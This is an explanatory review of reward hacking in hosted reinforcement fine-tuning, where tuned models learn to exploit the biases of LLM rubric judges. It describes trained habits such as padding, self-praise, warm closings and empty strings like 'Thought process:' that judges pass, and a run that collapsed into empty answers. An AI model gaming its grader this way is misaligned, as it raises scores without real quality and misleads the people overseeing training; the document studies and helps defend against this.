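# How models trained by reinforcement fine-tuning exploit the biases of rubric judges

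## How hosted reinforcement fine-tuning uses a model as grader

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) is further training in which a grader scores a model's sampled answers and the training process makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In hosted RFT, a company such as OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon runs the training on its own machines, and a customer supplies a file of prompts and a grader. A few lines of code are enough to grade a sum or a yes-or-no label. They are not enough to grade a medical explanation or a legal summary, so the customer can use a second language model, called the judge. The written instructions and criteria the judge uses to score answers are called the rubric.

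The judge's score then serves as the training reward. It stands in for the quality the customer wants, and training responds only to this score. But judges systematically give some answers credit for wording, length or tone that adds nothing to the content, and a model that produces thousands of scored answers is likely to produce some that benefit from this bias. Much of the controlled evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train, so it is unclear for nearly every finding how far it applies to the hosted services.

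### The training loop

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists five steps for the customer: write a grader, upload the prompts, start the job, monitor the intermediate versions of the model, and deploy the result. Each line of the uploaded file holds a prompt and any other fields the grader needs, typically a reference answer (a known good answer to compare against). A few dozen to a few hundred lines are enough to start.

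The platform then takes a prompt from the file and samples several answers from the tuned model, the model under training. It runs the grader on each answer to get a numerical score. Then it adjusts the model's weights with a policy-gradient update, which makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. It repeats this cycle until the file runs out or the customer stops the job.

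Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs the same loop. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* names Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the update rule, which compares multiple answers to the same prompt. On SageMaker, AWS's service for building and training models, customers can set the number of answers per prompt from 1 to 32, according to AWS's *RFT*.

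Supervised fine-tuning gives the model fixed correct answers to imitate. In RFT, only the grader has the reference answer, and the tuned model learns by trial and error what scores well. OpenAI therefore warns that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve through RFT, and that starting scores have to vary. OpenAI also wants tasks to be "guess-proof", because a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. The problem extends well beyond guessing, since the update is based on the score, with no information about why the answer received it.

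### OpenAI's score_model grader

OpenAI offers graders that match strings, measure text similarity or run Python code, and a multigrader that combines several graders by a formula. The `score_model` grader uses a language model as judge, and OpenAI's *Graders* documents it in full. A customer configures it with the name of the judge model, a score range such as 0 to 1, sampling settings and a prompt.

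The prompt is a template with placeholders in double curly braces, which the platform fills from two sources: `item`, the current line of the customer's file, and `sample`, the answer the tuned model has just produced. For example, the platform replaces `item.reference_answer` with the reference answer and `sample.output_text` with the answer to be scored. The rest of the prompt stays the same for the whole job.

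When the template is complete, the platform sends it to the judge and requests a reply with two fields. The `result` field holds the score. The `steps` field lists reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion, which gives the judge some room to reason about the score. The platform uses only `result` as the reward, truncating it to the set range or recording zero if it is not a number.

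The last two rules have side effects. If the range ends at 1 and the judge returns 8, as it might after slipping into a ten-point scale, truncation turns the 8 into full marks. A garbled judgment scores zero, which is the bottom of a range from 0 to 1 but the middle of a range from −1 to 1. OpenAI suggests −1.0 as a value the judge could return when an answer fails some condition. If a customer widens the range to allow that, an answer whose judgment is garbled scores higher than one that fails the condition.

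OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning has an example about a fictional company, Copernicus, whose customers send questions about its security policy. The tuned model must reply with a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A string check scores the label as 0 or 1. GPT-4o scores the explanation, using a prompt that contains the full policy, descriptions of what earns 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and some graded sample answers. The reward is the average of the two scores, so a correct label with an explanation worth 0.75 earns 0.875.

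Microsoft Foundry, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, has the same `score_model` type and template syntax. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* adds that model graders can score the same answer differently on different calls, and it recommends grading with code where a customer needs repeatable scores.

### Amazon's Lambda function

AWS puts a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand, between the judge and the training algorithm. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, the function receives a list of records, each with an identifier, the conversation up to and including the tuned model's reply, and metadata such as a reference answer. For each identifier, it must return an `aggregate_reward_score` and a list of named metrics. Customers can write the function to call a judge model, query an outside service, do arithmetic,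 or combine several checks. AWS advises customers with complex evaluations to raise the function's time limit from the default of 3 seconds to as much as 15 minutes.

Customers who don't want to write code can choose "Model as Judge" in the Bedrock console, pick a judge that Bedrock hosts, and type in instructions and scoring guidelines. The console converts these settings into a Lambda function. AWS's *GraderConfig* lists a Lambda grader as the only type in the API, and AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* describes only custom Lambda functions.

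Customers can use the Lambda function to help counter a judge's biases. It could withhold a score from answers above a certain length, keep the lower of two judges' scores, or look up whether a cited document exists. OpenAI's multigrader allows some of this, since a customer can add a Python check and combine its score with the judge's using functions such as `min`. But OpenAI's Python graders have no network access, so they can't look up cited documents. AWS leaves the defences to the customer, and its only advice on the subject is to keep scores "normalized and non-exploitable".

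### One overall score or a list of criteria

The Copernicus prompt requires the judge to give an explanation a single overall score. The alternative is to split the rubric into criteria, have the judge decide each one separately, and add up the results with a formula.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of computing a reward from a rubric. They had a language model write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, then tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the "explicit" version, the judge answered yes or no on each criterion, and a weighted sum of the answers gave the reward. In the "implicit" version, the judge received all the criteria together and returned one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall. Fixed weights gave more control and made the reward easier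 to interpret, but the researchers found they could be brittle.

Compared with a judge that had no rubric, the implicit version produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the 31% could be skill at satisfying GPT-4o-mini. The GPQA-Diamond gain, which hardly depends on a judge's preferences, was much smaller. Rubrics do seem to help, but it is less clear how much.

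Cost also affects the choice. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, and their rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. A separate call for every criterion would take about 120 judge calls per prompt, compared with 16 for one overall rating of each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of how to limit the exploitation of rubrics, compromises by using one call per answer to get a yes or no for every criterion.

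Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the weighted formula in its general form. Each criterion has a weight. Criteria that describe something desirable have positive weights, and criteria that describe a fault have negative ones. With the minus signs dropped, the reward is:

**reward = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ total weight**

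The result always lies between 0 and 1. For example, one medical prompt from Gunjal and colleagues describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because a rapid full correction can cause complications. Three of the published rubric's criteria are that the answer applies the formula correctly (+5), explains why only a partial correction comes first (+4), and gives the full amount without mentioning the risk (−1). Ignoring signs, these weights total 10.

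| Answer | Formula (+5) | Reason for partial dose (+4) | Full dose, no warning (−1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 780, recommends 150, gives no reason | met | not met | avoided | (5 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| The same answer, but the judge wrongly credits a reason | met | credited | avoided | (5 + 4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 1.0 |
| Calculates 780, recommends all of it, gives no warning | met | not met | present | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 |
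| Blank | not met | not met | avoided | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 |

One false positive, where the grader gives credit the answer does not deserve, raises the first answer from 0.6 to a perfect score. The third answer recommends more than five times the reference dose but scores only 0.1 less than the first. The gap is this small because the example leaves out another criterion in the full rubric, worth 5, for recommending 150 mEq. Even the blank answer earns some credit, because it contains no faults.

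For their explicit version, Gunjal and colleagues reworded negative criteria as positive ones ("avoids misinformation"), which turns the formula into an ordinary weighted average. Mahmoud and colleagues included negative weights in the formula, but every weight in their datasets was positive, so their experiments did not test negative weights. On a hosted service, a customer can compute the formula in a Lambda function, or give each criterion its own `score_model` grader and write the sum into a multigrader.

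### What the judge can and cannot check

A judge relies on the text in its prompt and whatever it retains from its own training. In the Copernicus example, GPT-4o receives the policy, the anchors, the reference answer and the tuned model's explanation, but not the customer's question or the label. Suppose the question is whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The policy doesn't cover this, so the right label is "needs review". The tuned model could give that label and then explain that yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest. The string check awards 1 for the label, and OpenAI's sample gradings give that exact explanation 0.5. Neither grader can detect that the label and the explanation contradict each other, so the answer gets a combined score of 0.75.

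The judge also can't see the tuned model's private reasoning. OpenAI's list of the sample fields a template can use includes the answer as text or structured data, tool calls, audio, and the standard response object, but not the reasoning that precedes the answer. Yet OpenAI's guide describes RFT as reinforcing the model's chain of thought, its step-by-step working, whenever the response scores well, so training can strengthen reasoning that no judge has read.

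The `score_model` specification also has no setting that gives the judge tools, so the judge can't open a cited paper or run a program. If the tuned model writes that it has double-checked a dose, the judge sees that sentence but no record of any checking. A reference answer helps only with the claims it covers, and the judge must rely on memory to assess any others.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often model judges make grading errors before any training. They took answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts and compared several candidate judges with a reference panel of three stronger judges, which came from different companies and were not used in training. GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected in 10.3% of its medical judgments and 19.8% of its science judgments. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, did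 so in 4.8% and 5.5%. The panel's judges are also language models and can be wrong, but the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. The answers came from an open-weight model outside any hosted service, but GPT-4o-mini is one of the judges OpenAI permits for RFT. It is also cheap, and the researchers cite cost as one reason weak judges remain common.

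### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without improving the quality that the reward stands for. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty rubrics before training, follows Skalse and colleagues (2022) in using a stricter definition, which requires the true objective to get worse. The broader definition is more useful for hosted RFT, because a customer who pays for training that raises the score but doesn't improve the model already has a problem.

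A tuned model can learn to exploit a judge's bias without intending to, and without representing the judge or the rubric at all. In the bicarbonate example, suppose that some sampled answers contain a vague phrase about "careful dosing" and that the judge accepts it as a reason for the partial dose. Those answers score 1.0, while similar answers without the phrase score 0.6, so the update makes the phrase more common.

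True quality can't be measured directly, so researchers and providers estimate it with a second evaluation. *Rubric Dropout* scores the same answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a large gap between the scores as the sign of hacking. OpenAI, which also uses the name "grader hacking", tells customers to compare the judge's scores with evaluations by human experts, because a model that has hacked its grader scores well with the judge and poorly with the experts.

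Microsoft suggests an easier check. Foundry plots the average reward on the training prompts and on a separate validation set, and Microsoft says that a significant divergence between the curves may indicate reward hacking. This would detect a model that has learned tricks specific to the training prompts. It is much weaker against a bias in the judge, because the same judge scores both sets, and a phrase that earns an undeserved high score on one prompt will probably do so on others. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues support this. They scored held-out test prompts throughout four training runs, and in every run the training judge's reward peaked at or just before the final checkpoint. In the two runs with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the reference panel's scores peaked around the middle of training, but a customer watching only the judge's validation curve would have seen no reason to stop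 there.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two sources of the problem. The judge may misapply the rubric, for example by giving credit for a reason the answer doesn't contain. Or the judge may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric is incomplete. With only the three criteria in the table, even a perfect judge would award 0.5 to the answer that recommends 780 mEq. A better judge helps with misapplied rubrics but can do little about incomplete ones.

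### The services in December 2026

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning, and its *Deprecations* gives the timetable. On 7 May 2026 the company closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

RFT ends sooner than that last date implies. OpenAI supported it only on o4-mini, and scheduled both that model and its tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) still gave that date two weeks beforehand. If OpenAI kept to that schedule, existing customers have no model left to tune by reinforcement and can no longer use the ones they had already tuned. The nine permitted judges are also being withdrawn. Four had the same October date, and o3 follows on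 11 December. The other four are versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which leave OpenAI's interface on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

Microsoft has continued to offer RFT. In June 2026, its documentation listed o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as available by invitation, with GPT-4o and o3-mini as judges. It did not list GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4.1-nano, which Microsoft (2026) had announced as additional judges in April. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026), a roundup of the company's announcements in late November, still included updates on training.

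Amazon offers a wider choice of models to tune, including open-weight ones. In April 2026 Bedrock supported Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. As of August, SageMaker's documentation divides RFT into training with code-based rewards and training with a language model as judge. It supplies five ready-made judge prompts for the second type, including one for grading by rubric, but doesn't specify which models do the judging. The open-weight models on Bedrock are the hosted models most similar to those in the published experiments, most of which train some version of Qwen.

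## How a small scoring bias becomes a trained habit

A tuned model can learn to trigger a judge's mistake only if something in the answer reliably sets it off, like the phrase about careful dosing in the bicarbonate example. It can't learn to cause a mistake that the judge makes at random. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

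**score = true quality + bias + noise**

True quality is what the customer wants more of. Bias is the part of the score that depends on features that add nothing to quality, such as length or a polite closing line. Noise is the random variation between calls to the same judge. The paper defines reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training while average true quality stays level or falls. If both rise, the run doesn't count as hacking, although the judge's scores still overstate the improvement.

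*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of flawed automatic checkers, reports a clear case of hacking in a small experiment. The flawed checker accepted 69.5% of the model's test answers before reinforcement training and 99.4% after, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeat runs showed the same pattern.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO, the update rule AWS names for Bedrock, converts each score in a group of answers to the same prompt into an advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard formula:

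**advantage = (answer's score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread around their mean. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish the sentence that raised the score from the padding around it.

Suppose the tuned model writes eight equally good answers. Six score 0.60, and two padded ones score 0.70 because the judge scores longer answers higher. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. Each padded answer gets an advantage of 0.075 ÷ 0.043, or about +1.73, and each plain answer gets about −0.58. The update makes padding more likely, even though the padded answers were no better.

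If the bias is only 0.01, the padded answers score 0.61. The scores' distances from the mean and their standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. For the same reason, a customer can't weaken a bias by shrinking the whole reward scale. *Rubric Dropout* points out that any constant multiplier on a rubric's score cancels in this step.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes code that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the variance, and adds 0.000001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54, which are still practically identical for the two sizes of bias.

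In this example, the advantages depend on how many of the eight answers are padded, not on the size of the bias. A single padded answer would get +2.65. If four were padded, they would each get +1 and the others −1. If all eight were padded, every advantage would be zero. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the whole group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of those rewards. The result also holds for any two score values, because GRPO removes their offset and scale. For groups of eight, the strength is 0.33 with one padded answer, 0.43 with two, 0.50 with four and zero with eight.

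Padding can therefore spread faster as it goes from rare to common. Once every answer is padded, the bias no longer drives any update, but the scores also don't train the model to stop padding.

A feature also has to appear in a sampled answer before training can reinforce it. If 1% of answers have the feature, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one. With groups of 32, the largest size SageMaker allows, about 28% do.

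Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. The padded answers' advantage is then +0.075 for the larger bias and +0.0075 for the smaller one, so a small bias has a small effect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a learned reward model instead of a rubric judge. Removing the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference in mathematics, where answers were scored only as right or wrong. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also left out the division when training on judge scores. AWS's Bedrock guide gives no formula for the advantage, so customers can't tell from it which version the service uses.

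### What noise and real differences change

In the worked example, the bias caused all the spread in the scores. In real groups, the answers also differ in quality and the judge adds noise. Both increase the standard deviation, so the bias accounts for less of each advantage. The table shows roughly how much higher the average advantage is for padded answers than for plain ones, assuming that two of the eight answers are padded and the other variation is unrelated to padding.

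| Standard deviation from quality and noise | Bias of 0.10 | Bias of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

A tiny bias is most dangerous when the answers are otherwise nearly equal. That is likely late in a successful run, when most answers already satisfy the rubric, so bias and noise can make up most of the remaining differences in score. AWS advises that RFT may be unnecessary if starting rewards are above 95%. The risk of rewarding bias is another reason to follow that advice, since such a run could have this problem from the start.

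Noise in one answer's score also changes the advantages of the other answers in its group. If the judge happens to give one plain answer 0.80 instead of 0.60, the padded answers' advantage drops from +1.73 to +0.71, even though their scores haven't changed. *SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect from a test in which one grader scored the same groups of answers twice during rubric-based training of Qwen3.5-9B. The two sets of scores could even produce updates in opposing directions.

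Over many groups, though, noise tends to average out while bias remains. With a bias of 0.01 and other variation of 0.10, the padded answers lead by only 0.10 on average, while chance alone moves that lead by about 0.9 in a single group. Averaged over 300 such groups, the chance variation shrinks to about 0.05, but the lead is still 0.10. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, likewise says that individual errors in rubric scores do limited damage unless they repeatedly push the model in the same wrong direction, and that a larger batch doesn't remove errors that do.

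Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards mostly support this. When a checker gives yes-or-no verdicts, random errors shrink the average difference in score between right and wrong answers. If it wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, 60% of the difference remains, so right answers still score higher on average. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% without the flips. But tolerance varies by model, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

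Real differences in quality can offset a bias or add to it. If the two padded answers were truly 0.10 worse than the rest, a bias of 0.10 in their favour would cancel the difference, and the group would produce no update. If they were truly better, training would favour padding even under an unbiased judge, and the bias would strengthen the effect.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much scoring errors matter by deliberately adding them to a code-based checker used to train two small open-weight models on arithmetic. Random errors mostly slowed learning. They then made the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean checker, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

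When the model opened with "Certainly", it mostly still worked through the sum, but with "python" it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. To measure the difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages that a perfect checker would have given the answers containing a trigger. They call this average the trigger's conditional advantage. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive value tended to produce a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value faded.

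The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than accepting them on both, even though it meant fewer errors at the start. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their review that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

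### CHERRL: one planted bias at a time

These arithmetic experiments had no rubric and no judge. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) to run a similar test on rubric-based training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, which gave a "clean" score. The same model, with separate instructions, checked the answer for one planted feature, and the reward was:

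**training reward = clean score + 0.5 if the feature is present**

This bonus is large enough that an answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.5 earns as much as a perfect answer without the feature.

Wang and colleagues planted each of four biases separately in two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions, which made eight settings. The lexical bias rewarded particular wording, such as "empower" in one dataset and "feel free" closings in the other. The tone bias rewarded blessings and similar warm closing phrases. The self-praise bias rewarded statements that the answer was good, and the format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure.

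Six of the eight produced hacking, with the training reward rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the first step at which two measures had both passed a threshold: the average gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the feature's share of top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

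| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset step | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | no hacking | – | – |
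| HealthBench | Format | no hacking | – | – |

### Discoverability

Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" to mean how soon a model begins to exploit a bias, and they explain it with the odds ratio in the last column. This is the odds that a successful answer (clean score above 0.5) contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, over the first 60 training steps. The ratio is above 1 when the feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 when it is less common. For example, if 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.11 and 0.20, and the ratio is about 0.54.

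Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio goes with a later onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads along with them, while low clean scores hold back a feature common in bad answers. This explanation closely matches the role of conditional advantage in the arithmetic experiments.

However, the evidence for the odds ratio as a predictor is fairly thin. The clearest contrast is between self-praise, at 0.53 and 0.57, and the other four values, which lie between 0.86 and 1.09. The run with the highest value began hacking later than two runs with lower values. The ratio also changes with the period measured. For the format bias on VerInstruct, it is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30.

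How often a feature appears at the start of training probably matters too. Wang and colleagues think hacking did not occur in two settings because warm closings are rare in instruction-following tasks and rigid three-part structures are rare in medical answers. They say longer training might have produced hacking there too, but they did not test this.

### Exploitability and the size of the bonus

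"Exploitability" is how fast the behaviour spreads once hacking has begun. In five of the six runs, the incidence of the planted feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start of hacking. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked the untuned Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern, 300 times per bias. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for the lexical pattern, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. They conclude that a pattern spreads more slowly if it is hard for the model to write. This is plausible but depends on a single run, because format was the only difficult pattern and only one of its two runs produced hacking.

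They also repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, onset came at step 133 with the 0.3 bonus, 91 with the original bonus and 70 with the 1.0 bonus. For the format bias on VerInstruct, the steps were 316, 301 and 262. The format pattern spread at the same pace with all three bonuses, reaching 20% prevalence at about step 170 and 30% at about step 311. The earlier onset may therefore come from how they measured it, because a larger bonus widens the gap between reward and clean score for the same number of formatted answers.

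Wang and colleagues' figures show no consistent link between odds ratio and onset when the two settings are compared, although they say the link holds at every bonus size. With a bonus of 0.3, the lexical bias has a lower odds ratio than the format bias (0.79 versus 0.88) but takes hold 183 steps sooner. The same reversal appears with a bonus of 1.0. Something other than the odds ratio, perhaps the difficulty of the format, must account for much of the difference in onset.

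Bonus size had a limited effect, which is roughly what would happen if the bonus caused most of the spread in a group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But even the smallest bonus was 30% of the clean scale, so CHERRL does not test whether a model would learn to exploit a bias of 0.01 in a real run.

### What the hacking cost

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models on benchmarks close to their training tasks. They used IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, for the models trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench for those trained on its medical questions.

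| Model | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained with no planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Trained with tone bias | – | 43.2 |
| Trained with format bias | 27.3 | – |
| Trained with self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On IFBench, all three hacked models did worse than the starting model. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone models improved slightly, but by less than half as much as the cleanly trained model. A customer who compared their HealthBench scores only with the starting model's would see progress and could easily miss the problem.

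Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. The model scored 9.6 points lower than with clean training on IFBench and 11.3 points lower on HealthBench. Self-praise also had the lowest odds ratios. This fits the "python" result, in which the rewarded behaviour replaced good work instead of appearing alongside it.

Reward hacking can damage a model without lowering its score on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked style matched the preferences of the benchmark's judge.

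### How far the CHERRL results carry

The clean score only approximates true quality. Two of the researchers checked it by scoring answers from 24 training steps themselves, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is small enough for the clean score to reveal the effects of a 0.5 bonus, but too large for it to reveal a natural bias of a few hundredths. The clean judge presumably has some biases of that size too.

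The planted biases were also unusually easy to exploit, since the second judge checked for a single feature and gave the full bonus whenever it found it. An ordinary judge's biases are probably weaker, less consistent and mixed together. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with an unmodified GPT-4o-mini show that hacking can occur without a planted bias, but the onset steps in CHERRL don't indicate when it would begin under an ordinary judge. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that estimates the onset from training logs without access to the clean scores.

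All the runs used one 4-billion-parameter model and one judge model, outside any hosted service. Gupta and Joshi list CHERRL among several central results that rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of model and judge. Qwen3 32B on Bedrock, the closest hosted counterpart, is eight times larger and would probably produce a rigid three-part format much more easily, so the format bias may not spread as slowly there.

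## Single tokens and reasoning openers that earn a pass

Wang and colleagues had to plant the biases they studied, but many unmodified judges already accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked judges to compare an answer with a reference answer, and found that many would pass a single colon, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A `score_model` grader makes the same comparison when its template includes a reference answer. The experiments did not use a hosted training service, but one of the judges was GPT-4o, which OpenAI and Microsoft have both offered as a judge for RFT.

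### Ten empty answers

In each test, the judge received a question, a reference answer and a response, and had to reply YES or NO without explanation. The response was always one of ten strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", or the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. None of these strings answers any question, so every YES is a false positive.

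The 18,252 questions came from five benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic, MATH contains high-school problems, and AIME contains olympiad-level ones. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and reasoning. Seven of the judges were general-purpose models, and three were models that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers.

The table gives false positive rates in percent. The third and fourth columns show which string worked best on each judge and how often it passed, averaged over the five benchmarks. The last column is the highest rate for any one string on any one benchmark.

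| Judge | Average, all ten strings | Most successful string | Its average | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | blank space | 87.1 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9 | blank space | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | "Solution" | 82.4 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 34.8 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3 | blank space | 35.1 | 54.1 |
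| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | colon | 19.5 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | blank space | 26.5 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7 | blank space | 45.2 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 13.8 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1 | blank space | 2.4 | 11.5 |

The rates depend heavily on the questions. Claude 4 never accepted a blank space on Multi-subject RLVR, but accepted one on 57.7% of MATH questions. Averaged over the ten strings, Claude 4's rate was highest on AIME (28.2%), where GPT-4o's was lowest (3.6%). Small changes in wording matter too. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 40.1% of the time, "The solution" 7.6%, and the Japanese word for "solution" 0.5%.

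This makes the highest reported error rate a poor guide to any particular job. Zhao and colleagues write that punctuation-only responses such as a colon cause errors in GPT-4o at rates of up to 35%, but that figure is for a blank space on GSM8K. The colon reached 24.4% on the same benchmark and averaged about 10% over all five benchmarks. The average over all ten strings can mislead in the other direction, because a tuned model needs only one string that works on most of the customer's prompts. The fourth column is therefore probably the closest to what matters in training.

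### The training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues discovered the flaw when one of their training runs failed. They were tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and early in the run the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. They then gave the tuned model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Most of the remaining answers were close variants. The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers correct.

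Good answers often begin with such phrases, so the tuned model already produces them and only has to learn to stop there. With yes-or-no rewards, the average reward for an empty answer is the share of questions on which the judge accepts it, while the average for a real attempt is roughly the model's success rate. The model gains by stopping only if the first is higher. Qwen2.5-72B accepts "Solution" on about 82% of questions, and few models in need of training would score higher with real attempts. GPT-4o accepts the most successful of the ten strings on about 35% of questions, so with it as the judge, an empty answer would score higher only on tasks where the tuned model succeeds less than about a third of the time.

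The collapse most likely starts on hard prompts. Suppose the model samples eight answers, its seven real attempts fail, and the judge accepts the eighth, which is empty. Under GRPO the empty answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the single padded answer in the earlier example. The collapsed run used REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, but with normalised rewards and four answers per prompt, so it would have reinforced the empty answer to a similar degree.

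Zhao and colleagues describe only one collapsed run. Gupta and Joshi report a second experiment with a yes-or-no judge, in which five of ten repeat runs on MATH collapsed, most of them to empty outputs within about 170 steps. A judge with this flaw can therefore cause collapse but doesn't always.

A customer who looked at the outputs would spot this kind of hacking at once, unlike most of the habits in later sections.

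### Why judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges pass these responses because they solve the problem themselves. The judge then compares its own answer, instead of the response, with the reference answer and replies YES when the two match.

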